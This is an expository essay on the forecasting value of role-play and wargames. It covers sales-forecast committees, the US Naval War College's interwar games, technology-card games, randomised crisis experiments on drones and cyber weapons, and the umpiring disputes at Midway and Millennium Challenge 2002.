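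Mark Chussil, a consultant who has worked on hundreds of business war games, scores pricing strategies rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Entrants in his Top Pricer Tournament choose a pricing strategy for an imaginary business, and a computer plays the strategies against one another. By September 2023 the tournament had more than 2,200 entrants and had required over 17 billion simulations, according to Chussil in *Can You Out-Strategize a Couple Thousand People?* An earlier article, *How the Very Best Strategists Decide*, reports 14,739 possible strategies in each of three generic industries.

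Chussil expected to do well because he had written the simulator and worked in competitive strategy for over 30 years, but he admits in *When I Was Wrong* that he did worse than he expected. This is a useful warning about experts' confidence, but the winning strategy is only the best one under the simulator's rules and against the other entries. Chussil himself contrasts the tournament with forecasting and says that what will happen is unknowable. The entries record how managers like to set prices, so they might still help a forecaster if someone compared them with the prices that real firms chose in similar markets.

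Companies make business wargames harder to score by acting on the results. If a company postpones a launch because players in a wargame predicted that a rival would cut its prices in response, nobody finds out whether the rival would have. But a company could easily record predictions that don't depend much on its own actions, such as whether a rival will open a factory it has already started building.

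Even a correct prediction of another firm's decision may not be enough to act on. In the Distribution Channel case, most role-playing groups correctly predicted that supermarkets would agree to sell the appliances. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the arrangement then led to substantial losses for the manufacturer, Philco. The role-players hadn't predicted how many appliances shoppers would buy.

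### Agreeing on a sales forecast

Companies often leave that sort of question to a committee. Software produces a forecast from past sales, and then people from marketing, production and forecasting decide whether to change it. Marketing tends to want a higher number so that the product doesn't run out, while production tends to want a lower one to avoid unsold stock. Fildes and colleagues studied four UK companies that worked this way and found persistent optimism, along with many small changes that didn't improve accuracy.

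Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011), in *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, recreated this kind of committee with 72 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each of the 24 groups had a forecasting executive, a marketing director and a production director. The students attended a separate briefing for their role. For each product, they received a short script, a graph of sales over 11 periods and a forecast for the twelfth.

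For 20 products, the students wrote down their own forecasts without talking, and the researchers averaged the three forecasts in each group. For another 20, each group discussed the product until its members agreed on a forecast. Eight groups started from the software's real forecasts, eight from forecasts that the researchers had raised by 15%, and eight from forecasts they had lowered by 15%.

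The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, regardless of whether the forecast was too high or too low. If 100 units sell, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. Each method has its own starting error because the two sets of products differed.

| Starting forecast | Private forecasts: starting error | Private forecasts: error of the average | Discussion: starting error | Discussion: error of the agreed forecast |
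|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's own | 12.52 | 13.80 | 11.43 | 11.50 |
| Raised by 15% | 19.77 | 18.01 | 19.71 | 17.59 |
| Lowered by 15% | 17.33 | 16.01 | 17.11 | 13.12 |

When the software's forecasts were sound, group discussion did not improve accuracy, and the averages of private forecasts were less accurate than the software's. According to the paper's abstract, both methods improved accuracy in this case, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

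Discussion was more useful when the starting forecasts were bad. It removed about four percentage points of error from the lowered forecasts but only two from the raised ones. Önkal and colleagues suggest that the students may not have wanted to change a forecast that looked like good news. Agreed forecasts also had smaller errors than averages in all three rows, though the difference was negligible for the raised forecasts once the researchers allowed for chance. Practice or extra time could explain some of that advantage, because every group made the private forecasts first and had about 50 minutes for them, compared with 110 for the discussions.

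All 24 groups had roles, so this experiment couldn't show whether roles made the forecasts more accurate. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012) tested that with 39 MBA students in groups of three. Seven groups had the same roles as before and six had none. All 13 groups discussed the same 20 products, starting from the software's own forecasts.

Groups with roles had an average error of 10.35%, about 12% smaller than the 11.73% for groups without roles. However, a difference this large would occur about one time in five even if roles had no effect. With only 13 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

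Roles did make the groups change the software's forecasts less. Groups with roles left 33% of the forecasts alone, compared with 8% for groups without roles, and their average change was about 4% rather than 9%. Perhaps the marketing and production directors blocked each other's changes. If so, roles would help mainly when the software's forecasts are already good, and a committee might get the same benefit from a rule against changing them without a specific reason.

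The groups with roles also more often agreed on forecasts that not every member preferred. After each discussion, the students wrote down the forecast they personally preferred. In the groups with roles, all three members preferred the agreed forecast for 44% of products, compared with 78% in the groups without roles.

Both experiments used artificial sales figures, which limits how far their results apply to companies. The students had a department's motives but not its inside information. A real marketing director may know that a big customer is about to leave, and companies invite people to these meetings partly for that kind of knowledge.

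### When a biased player makes a better forecast

In the 2011 experiment, participants' roles affected their private forecasts. When participants started from the software's own forecasts, those playing marketing directors made forecasts that were 8.93% too high on average, while those playing production directors made forecasts that were 9.43% too low. The forecasts of those playing forecasting executives were only 0.49% too high.

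The size of this effect isn't very informative, because the researchers had told the students which direction to favour. In one sample script that Önkal and colleagues published in 2012, the marketing director "would be happier with the forecast set higher than the model prediction". The bias confirms that the students took their roles seriously.

Older experiments suggest that people also become biased with less encouragement. In 1961, Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same numbers and found that their forecasts depended on whether they had been cast as cost analysts or sales analysts. Statman and Tyebjee repeated the experiment in 1985, with consistent results. Green notes that the mock lawyers in Babcock and colleagues' 1995 experiment, who disagreed about what a fair judgment would be, also interpreted the same briefing material in self-serving ways.

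This bias can improve a forecast if the real people share it, and making the players more objective would then make the forecast worse. Suppose a neutral reader thinks $100,000 would be a fair settlement of a lawsuit and expects the two sides to agree on it. The complainant's lawyer thinks $120,000 is fair, and the defendant's lawyer thinks $80,000 is. Players with the same biases will be $40,000 apart and may end up in court, as the real parties might.

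If a product is going to sell 270 units, a marketing director with the average bias from the 2011 experiment would forecast about 294, and a production director about 245. The forecast may affect sales to some extent, since a high target could make the sales staff try harder (an argument the marketing directors read in their briefing), but sales still depend on whether customers want the product.

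A committee can cancel out some of this bias. The average bias of the three roles in the 2011 experiment was almost exactly zero:

(8.93 − 9.43 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ −0.003%

The averaged forecasts still had an error of 13.80%, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average bias but not in the average error. If forecasts are 10% too high for one product and 10% too low for the next, the average bias is zero but the average error is 10%. How much the biases cancel also depends on the mix of roles. With two marketing directors and one production director, the same biases would give a forecast that was 2.8% too high.

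Real companies have had trouble with this kind of bias, particularly when forecasting sales of new products. Armstrong and colleagues cite Tull's 1967 survey of product launches, which found a median error of 26% and a median optimistic bias of about 22%. They also cite Staelin and Turner (1972), who attributed up to 60% of the error in a sales force's forecasts to bias. Neither study involved role-play, but managers who have championed a product can be optimistic about it without being assigned a role.

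Role-playing the same committee meeting with a pushy marketing director would be a sensible way to predict the number the committee adopts, biases included, although nobody appears to have tested this. That prediction would help a parts supplier, because the company's orders depend on the adopted number. But it could be a poor forecast of how many customers will buy the product, which is what the company itself needs to know. For that, the company should ask people for estimates that don't reflect what their departments want.

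Business wargames can easily mix up predictions of competitors' moves with sales forecasts. A team playing a rival might announce a price cut and add that it will win 10% of the market. The price cut may be a useful prediction, because the rival's managers want to win too. The 10% is an estimate from people who are trying to win, so the company should get that number from someone else.

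## How a new technology enters a wargame

Arden's organiser made a technology forecast by writing that both home batteries would pass their tests by March, and the players had no way to check it. People who run exercises about advanced AI do much the same when they write a schedule of capabilities. A rule that gives a bomber a certain chance of hitting a ship is also a technology forecast. Players bring their own beliefs too, and in one game described below, some used a weapon that nobody had given them.

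A lot can depend on a single number. Suppose ten bombers attack an aircraft carrier and the rule book gives each a 20% chance of a hit. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the rule book gives each bomber a 5% chance, the figure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Players in the first game will probably decide that carriers are fragile, and players in the second will worry less, but neither group will have learned anything about bombs.

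The rules leave players to decide what to do about a fragile carrier, though. They might keep it away from the battleships, attack first or leave it in port, and their opponents might focus on finding it. Play can provide evidence about choices like these. It can also reveal consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out because they depend on dozens of rules and moves at once.

Game of Drones is a wargame described in *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Washington think tank CNAS. Its designers wanted to know how different actors would use drones, and whether they would use them differently from traditional air power. A designer can study these questions without knowing when a better drone will arrive, but the answers apply only to drones that perform roughly as the designer assumed.

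### The US Navy games the aircraft of the future

The most famous example is from the US Naval War College, where officers played out a war with Japan in wargames during the 1920s and 1930s. The naval historian Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that these games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a battleship fleet into one built around carriers.

Students commanded both sides and moved their fleets on charts. Schneider showed a 110-page rule book from 1923 in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution webinar with Friedman and Jon Scott Logel of the College's wargaming department. The book covers gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. Logel said that in the 1930s the staff could need 57 minutes to work out the results of three minutes of play.

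Aircraft were the hardest technology to write rules for because they were improving so quickly. According to Friedman, the College's rules greatly reduced some of the limitations of existing aircraft so that students could see what might be possible within a few years. The College's staff had therefore made a technology forecast before the students began to play. Officers in the fleet, who knew what their aircraft couldn't do, often found the results artificial or even rigged in favour of impractical technology.

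They had a point, because the students couldn't have found out by playing whether aircraft would improve. Aircraft did improve enormously, as the College had assumed, but if progress had stalled, the officers would have learned from the same games to rely on aircraft that didn't exist.

#### What the players learned

Given those aircraft, the students learned a good deal about how to use them and what would go wrong. Aircraft losses in the games were very heavy, and Friedman credits those losses with the Navy's decision to set up programmes that could train enough pilots. The Japanese navy, by contrast, planned for a single battle and ran out of experienced pilots.

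The games also suggested that bombs would often put a carrier's flight deck out of action. Under the early rules, only a shipyard could repair the deck, so one hit could remove a carrier from an entire campaign. The Navy therefore looked for decks that could be repaired quickly. Japanese carriers didn't have them, and the *Shōkaku*, damaged at the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, missed the Battle of Midway a month later. The games had shown why the Navy should want a repairable deck, but nobody in Newport had predicted that engineers would manage to build one.

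Some lessons were about tactics. Commander Roscoe MacFall, a student, devised circular formations for the fleet, and another student, Chester Nimitz, later persuaded the Navy to adopt them. Logel thinks Ernest King's experience in a 1933 game influenced his recommendation to separate the carriers from the main body of the fleet. College staff also tracked the torpedoes carried by heavy cruisers in the games. Most were still on board when the ships sank, so the College advised against fitting them.

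Perhaps the broadest effect was on officers who didn't fly. Both sides had aircraft in game after game, so everyone had to think about them. The Hoover Institution gives the examples of Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers at Midway, and William Halsey, who arrived at the College as a destroyer specialist and left wanting aviation training.

The most influential game, in 1933, had little to do with new technology. The American plan was to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve the Philippines. The American side usually won the big battle in these games because it had more ships. But Captain Van Auken, the College's evaluator, noticed that most of the American battleships had finished the 1933 game with holes below the waterline. The anchorages in the southern Philippines had no dry dock, so the damaged ships would have to keep their pumps running there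 and would eventually sink, while the Japanese ships could go home for repairs.

Van Auken compared the game with earlier ones in which students had played the same war, and his report reached the Chief of Naval Operations. As Friedman told the Hoover Institution audience, the Navy then replaced the direct route with a step-by-step advance, which is how it fought the war. All the necessary facts about holes, pumps and docks were available before anyone played, but it was through playing the game that an experienced officer put them together.

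It is hard to say how much credit the games deserve for the victory. The Navy was also running full-scale fleet exercises in the same years, and the staff used each to improve the other. Friedman acknowledges that after the College lost its influence in the mid-1930s, the Navy drew up a building programme heavy in battleships, and that the approach of war and pressure from President Roosevelt changed the situation. He also compares the American navy with the British and Japanese ones, which gamed differently and put less emphasis on carriers or amphibious assault, but the three navies differed in many other ways. StrategyPage's *Wargaming and the Pacific War*, a review of his book, describes the war as decided by a very narrow margin in the carrier battles of 1942. A few hours of bad luck at Midway could have given the same games a much worse reputation.

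#### What the rules got wrong

Some errors came from poor intelligence. In the Hoover Institution webinar, Friedman said that the Navy couldn't find out how thick an enemy ship's deck armour was or how well enemy shells' fuses worked. It also didn't know about Japan's torpedoes. An ordnance officer later complained bitterly in a paper that the College taught officers to fight using details about the enemy that the College didn't have.

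Admiral William Sims, the College's president after the First World War, used game results to argue that the United States had got a bad deal in the Washington Naval Treaty. Friedman found that Sims had credited British guns with far more power than they had, an error that supported his argument. With the right numbers, the American fleet did rather better than the British one. Anyone who read only the game results would have taken them as evidence about the treaty.

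The designers also left out lucky hits, because they didn't want students to win by luck. In the Newport games, HMS *Hood*, the British battlecruiser that blew up in 1941, would have survived. Leaving out lucky hits may have been sensible for teaching, but it makes the games a poor guide to how often a fleet suddenly loses a major ship.

It makes little sense to ask whether the games as a whole were accurate, because players could correctly predict how a weapon would be used even when they didn't know how well it performed. The College didn't know how good Japan's torpedoes were. Yet officers playing the Japanese side made risky night torpedo attacks almost automatically, because the situation favoured them, and the real Japanese navy did the same.

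### Nimitz and the kamikazes

Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later said that so many people had played out the war with Japan at the Naval War College, in so many different ways, that nothing in it surprised him: "Absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics toward the end of the war." People often quote this as evidence that wargames can predict a war.

Logel told the Hoover Institution audience that the familiar version of the quotation dates from 1962, when the College obtained it by corresponding with Nimitz, who had retired. Nimitz was therefore recalling a victory from some 17 years earlier, at the request of the institution he was praising. Logel prefers a speech that Nimitz gave to the College's graduates on 5 December 1941, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In it, Nimitz made the much more believable claim that their education had trained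 them to think about a problem in similar ways, act independently and carry out a general plan.

Friedman repeated the line about the kamikazes in the webinar, but he found several other surprises in his own research. Besides the torpedoes, the College hadn't expected Japanese crews to be so bad at controlling damage to their ships. It also never played a large-scale submarine campaign against Japanese trade, although Nimitz had been a submariner and a few smaller games covered submarine attacks. Friedman thinks the reason was mainly political. The College expected Britain and other powerful countries to be neutral, and American submarines might have sunk their ships by mistake. The rules used in the 1930s presumably didn't include an atomic bomb either.

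Nimitz may have meant only that the main kinds of situation had come up in play. That is more plausible, since students had fought over islands, lost carriers to air attack and spent weeks looking for an enemy fleet. But officers who play a war often enough, and in enough different ways, will act out most of what could happen, including much that never does. To judge the games as forecasts, someone would have to count how often each event came up and compare the common ones with what happened in the war.

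The kamikazes are an exception. They were a new use of aircraft, and play is supposed to be good at finding new uses, but no player ordered a pilot to crash into a ship. According to Friedman, the games' description of the Japanese side even listed fanatical bravery under "racial characteristics". Friedman says that the Americans who played the Japanese side played it as Americans, which may explain why they missed the tactic.

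### Ranking equipment that nobody has built

The Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, which NATO designed, puts its assumptions about technology on cards, where they are easier to see. Each card describes an "Idea of System", a piece of equipment that doesn't exist yet.

DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, plays its own version in two parts. In the first, two teams brainstorm systems that could help friendly forces achieve their objectives in short scenarios set on an overseas mission. According to DRDC's *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1* (2012), scientists and members of the armed forces produced 47 cards over two days in October 2010, criticising one another's ideas as they went. In the second part, planned for January 2011, players would use the cards in a series of seminar wargames to judge how disruptive each system might be.

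The slides *Concept Development Assessment Games* describe a closely related game in which a Blue team represents the organiser's own side and a Red team represents its adversary. Both teams combine technical experts with people who have operational experience, often in the military. The teams use the cards to work on a planning task in a scripted scenario, then confront each other in front of a board that discusses and challenges their plans. The organisers collect data throughout.

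A card might describe a swarm of small underwater drones that can find every mine in a harbour within an hour. Blue plans to clear a port overnight with the swarm and land troops at dawn. Red scatters hundreds of cheap decoys so that Blue's divers will waste days checking them. The organisers now have a use for the swarm, a countermeasure and perhaps a reason to rank the card lower. They still don't know whether anyone can build a swarm that searches that fast.

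Ranking the systems by their impact in play can produce a list of priorities. *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*, from FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, reports on a Nordic series that used the same kind of cards. The team picked the 11 systems with the highest overall impact in play and then assessed them further. The second stage is wise because a system's impact in play depends on the performance figures on its card. If one scientist writes that the swarm needs an hour and a more cautious colleague writes that it needs a day, the first card will probably rank higher, so the method can favour optimistic estimates. An organiser could reduce the problem by asking someone else to set the figures, or by having people play each card twice, once with a good version of the system and once with a mediocre one.

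Players may also use the cards too conservatively. Van Der Hulst reports that in earlier games about future capabilities at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, players struggled to abandon their current mindset. They may treat a new system as a slightly better version of something they already own.

Nobody seems to have published a check of how these rankings turned out. The Canadian cards are now 16 years old, so a check would be feasible. A researcher could find out which of the 47 systems exist, what armed forces use them for and how opponents have tried to defeat them. The researcher should score these separately, since a system that nobody managed to build provides little evidence about whether the players judged its uses well.

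### Changing only the technology

The War College couldn't replay its games and change only the aircraft. Some researchers now do something close to that by giving several teams the same crisis, varying one fact about the technology between teams, and comparing their decisions.

This design removes some of the errors that make a single game hard to interpret. Suppose teams always order attacks 20 percentage points more often than they would in a real conflict, because nobody really dies. If 70% of teams attack with one technology and 50% with another, the true figures would be 50% and 30%, but the difference would still be 20 points. The comparison would be biased if the low stakes affected one group more than the other.

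#### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used this method to study whether countries retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. His 28 players all had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each representing American military planners, and gave them 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

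In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a plane whose four crew members all died. All three teams with the crewed plane recommended a military strike on Katunia. None of the drone teams did, preferring measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

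Seven games is very few, but the two groups split completely. If exactly three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was a one in 35 chance that random assignment would put those three in the crewed-aircraft group.

Lin-Greenberg also had notes on the teams' discussions, which a survey wouldn't have provided. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They worried about looking weak more than he had expected, but most thought a strike would be too escalatory. The teams that had lost a crew talked about deterring further attacks and protecting America's reputation, and some players sounded angry.

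The two groups' scenarios also differed in the aircraft's price and in whether anyone died. The crewed plane costs about $17 million and the drone just over $4 million, but price probably wasn't important, because the teams that lost the crewed plane never mentioned it. The plane's crew had also died. To separate the effect of the deaths, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers using a similar story in which the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers supported a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

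Real events fit the result fairly well. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But Lin-Greenberg opens his article with these incidents, so they aren't an independent test of his theory. Another of his examples fits the result less well. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not bomb North Korea. Lin-Greenberg notes that elected leaders may have different preferences from the officers who advise them, so his game might predict the officers' advice better than the leaders' decisions.

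Restraint after each incident also doesn't mean fewer attacks overall, and comparing responses to a single shootdown can't measure the total. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more likely to shoot down drones if they expect little retaliation. If the chance of a retaliatory strike falls from 60% to 10% per shootdown, but there are six times as many shootdowns, the expected number of retaliatory strikes stays the same.

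#### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams. Many scholars had feared that a country whose nuclear command system was open to cyber attack would fire first, before it lost the ability to fire. The experiment tested whether players would do this.

Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State. In the first scenario, Other State, an equally powerful neighbour, has stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, Other State invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a cyber weapon that could stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether Other State had one that could do the same to Our State. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from 16 types of action.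 There was no opposing team or umpire, so every team faced the same two scenarios.

| Who has the cyber weapon | Teams putting nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only Our State | 41% | 21% |
| Both states | 38% | 11% |
| Only Other State | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The vulnerable teams didn't rush to fire, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon themselves. Having it also seems to have encouraged plans to destroy Other State's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes.

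If the four groups were about the same size, the 21% and 11% in the last column represent roughly six teams and three teams. All nine were in the half of the teams that had the cyber weapon, and the chance of that is about one in 500 if the weapon made no difference. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less certain because it depends on about three teams.

Schneider and her colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence. This is debatable because the handout told teams that their weapon had a "high probability of success", so teams that trusted the handout were just following the scenario. The researchers reply that teams played down their own vulnerability, which the handout described in nearly identical words. The teams that received no cyber weapon are better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of them included one in their plans anyway, and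 many of those relied on it heavily. These players had made their own technology forecast, and the game had no umpire to rule on whether the weapon existed.

The researchers gave the teams a more powerful weapon than they thought realistic. They say it would be unlikely to exist unless a country had a very centralised command system with few backups. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect on decisions, a weaker one wouldn't either. This reasoning holds for the vulnerable teams, which didn't fire first even under an extreme threat, but not for the teams that had the weapon, because they might have been far more careful with one that worked half the time.

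Some of the vulnerable teams also gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyber attack couldn't stop them from retaliating. The researchers found this alarming, and counting only the nuclear attacks would not have revealed the danger.

Varying the technology doesn't always change what players do. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports randomised crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI, which had no observable effect on their strategy. Players may not have cared about the difference, or may not have known how to use the information.

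#### Would real leaders do the same?

Nobody can check the nuclear results against real cases, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Most players were senior professionals, but only about 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, and about 18% were students or early in their careers. Sessions lasted about three hours, whereas a real cabinet would have longer to discover that the cyber weapon had stopped working and would know that its own cities could be destroyed.

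The lack of an opponent makes the teams in both experiments comparable, but it is a problem because it removes the interaction that seems to help role-players predict conflicts. Katunia couldn't apologise, and Other State couldn't repair its command system or notice that Our State had moved its bombers. The results are evidence of how players first react to a described technology, but not of how a crisis would end.

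Lin-Greenberg's result will be easier to check. Countries keep shooting down one another's drones, so a researcher could write down predictions from new games and compare them with the next 20 incidents. The researcher would also have to record what each side had at stake, because leaders may send drones on missions where they would care less about losing any aircraft, crewed or not.

### Technology forecasts that people have scored

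*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared technology forecasts made by methods other than role-play and wargames, grouping them by method and several other characteristics. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts that drew on groups of experts had the most predicted events that happened. Experts therefore seem to be better at predicting whether a technology will arrive, and quantitative methods seem to be better for predicting when.

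Kott and Perconti (2018) asked a panel of experts to judge forecasts of military technology in 2020 that various authors had published in the 1990s. They reported the results in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. Overall accuracy was quite high, but it differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. The study covered only published forecasts, which may not represent everything that military planners expected at the time.

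Neither study's main findings include a score for forecasts produced by a wargame. There may be little to score, because game designers usually set the technology's performance and arrival date themselves. A historian could start with the College's rules for aircraft, comparing the ranges and bomb loads in each edition with those of the aircraft the Navy was flying five years later. This would test the rule writers' forecasts rather than the players'.

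An organiser who needs a date for a technology's arrival in a scenario would do better to get it from a trend or a panel of experts than from the players. Even a good forecast of this kind can be wrong by years, so it would also make sense to give some teams an early date and others a late one. If all the teams make the same decision, the date may not matter much.

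## How umpires turn moves into results, and how military games compared with events

Even if everyone agrees on what a weapon can do, someone has to decide what happens when a player uses it. An umpire may decide during the game, or a rule writer may have decided years earlier. Either decision is a forecast of what the player's move would cause, and the rest of the game depends on it.

Military games have predicted some important events and missed others. Nobody appears to have scored enough of them to say how often their results match a real war. In two of the most famous games, the people in charge brought sunken ships back into play.

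### One attack, four ways to rule on it

In an invented naval game, the Red side sends ten speedboats packed with explosives at a Blue supply ship guarded by one frigate.

An expert umpire might be a retired officer who once commanded a frigate. She thinks a frigate's guns would stop nine of the boats but not the tenth, so she rules that the supply ship is out of action for three days. She can allow for fog or a tired crew, which a rule book might not mention. But her ruling depends on her opinion of speedboats, and another umpire might have ruled that the ship sank. According to Curry, the "free" Kriegsspiel of about 1870 dispensed with many formal rules and relied on umpires who had recently seen combat. Umpires can't have that kind of experience with a weapon that has never been used.

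Under fixed rules, the umpire compares the two sides' strengths. The boats have an attack strength of ten and the frigate a defence of five, so the umpire looks up a ratio of two to one and rolls a ten-sided die. The attack fails on a one to three, damages the supply ship on a four to eight, and sinks it on a nine or ten. The umpire rolls a six, so the supply ship is damaged. The rule writer's opinion of speedboats now matters instead of the umpire's, because he decided that an attack at these odds would sink a ship a fifth of the time.

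Dice can also produce freak results. Rubel describes a game at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force beat a larger Blue fleet after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. A Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Hundreds of runs would show how rare such a result is, but most wargames are run only once. Some designers therefore leave out the die and always give the same result for the same ratio, which makes the effect of the players' decisions clearer but removes luck from the war.

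In a matrix game, the players argue about the result. Red says what the boats will do and why it will work, and the other players say why it won't. In one common version, the umpire rolls two ordinary dice, adds one for each good reason and subtracts one for each good objection, and the attack succeeds on a total of seven or more. Red points out that it is dark, the boats are small and the frigate's crew is exhausted. Blue answers that the frigate has a helicopter in the air. If the umpire accepts all four points, Red needs to roll at least a five, which has an 83% chance. If she decides that darkness makes no difference to a ship with radar, Red needs at least a six, and the chance falls to 72%. The result therefore depends partly on which arguments the umpire believes, and a persuasive player can change her mind.

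A computer model might follow every boat and calculate when the frigate's radar detects it and whether each burst of gunfire hits. It can handle far more detail than an umpire with a table, but its assumptions are harder to find. Curry examined a training program that represented every soldier individually. The simulated soldiers all responded to orders at the same speed, so a brigade of 3,000 could attack about as promptly as a platoon of 30.

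Numbers in written rules can look more objective than an umpire's opinion without being more reliable. Curry compared four declassified sets of army rules from the 1970s and 1980s on the same event, a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain 750 metres away. The chance of destroying the Chieftain was 96% in a British game, 69% in the American game Firefight, 50% in a Canadian game and 6% in another American game, Dunn Kempf. The British figure is for a single shot, while the others are for a turn of 30 or 40 seconds. This makes the 6% look even stranger, since a crew could presumably fire at least once in that time.

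Curry didn't check the four figures against real combat, so his comparison can't show which was the most accurate. He cites a historical analysis by Rowlands, who concluded that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in live operations than in realistic exercises, and ten times worse in exercises than on a firing range. A designer who used hit rates from the range would therefore overestimate hit rates in combat by a factor of about 100.

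### Working backward from the ending

In the examples so far, the umpire or the rules work out the result of a move. Rubel describes umpires who instead start with the situation the organisers need and work backwards. The organisers might need an amphibious landing to study by Wednesday afternoon, so the umpires look at the players' latest moves and invent a plausible set of battles that leads to one. Rubel considers this legitimate for finding defects in plans or showing how things are connected, but says that nobody can use such a game to see who would win.

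A game's result can mislead people who forget how it was produced. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, the American players had to act quickly on the brink of war to avoid severe losses. A small cell of experts stood in for the country's national leaders, and the game's directors pushed them to decide fast and aggressively. The American commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly. The conclusion afterwards was that computer networks had made command very fast. Rubel rejects this because the political decisions were so unrealistic, and much of the speed came from the directors' pressure.

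Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers not to let the sponsor or other interested parties adjudicate or play their own side, and to have them play Red, the opposing side, instead. In the same report, they recommend written adjudication rules "approved by the sponsor". This partly undoes the protection, because the sponsor can still approve rules that favour its own side. An independent review board, which they also recommend, would be a better check.

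#### The carriers at Midway

In May 1942, aboard the battleship *Yamato*, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet wargamed its coming operations, including the attack on Midway. The best-known account is in *Midway*, a 1955 book by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya was one of the umpires.

During the game, land-based American aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' planes were away bombing Midway. Okumiya rolled dice, as the rules required, and ruled that the Americans had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, who was presiding, cut the hits to three. The *Kaga* still sank, but the *Akagi* was only slightly damaged. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered operations against New Caledonia and Fiji.

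A month later, the Japanese lost four carriers at Midway, including both of these. The game's forecast was that land-based bombers would sink the carriers, but in the battle those bombers hit none of them. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The usual story of arrogant officers ignoring a correct forecast leaves out this difference. Ugaki may have had good grounds for thinking that nine hits was too many.

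Bringing back the *Kaga* is much harder to defend, because even Ugaki's own ruling had sunk it. The umpires returned it to play for the next operation, which needed a carrier. According to the book, Ugaki also asked what the fleet would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its planes were away, and got a vague answer. That exchange was the more useful warning, and it didn't depend on a dice roll. But Fuchida and Okumiya were writing after a disastrous defeat, and they may have remembered most clearly whatever seemed to foreshadow it.

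#### The fleet in the Gulf

The U.S. Naval Institute's article *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) mentions the Midway story in discussing an American exercise whose umpires had also restored sunken ships.

Congress required Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officials involved for *Millennium Challenge*, which puts the cost at $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part over three weeks, some in a computer simulation and others in live manoeuvres. A Blue team of 350 played the American forces of 2007, and a Red team of 90 played a country that resembled Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead Red and promised that Red could win.

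Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper decided that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying planes, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the American fleet. He had kept his plans off the radio by using couriers and signal lights. By Zenko's account, 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank in five or ten minutes. The website Just Security puts the number at 16.

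Van Riper wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) for his superiors during the exercise's last days, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. The report goes through the losses ship by ship and compares the findings of a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare with the rulings of the exercise's control group. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, it reached that number by working out the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

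The simulation had wrongly favoured Red because of an unnoticed flaw that stopped one type of Blue missile from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the number of ships lost fell by one. This is a good way to test a disputed ruling, though it dealt only with the one flaw they had found.

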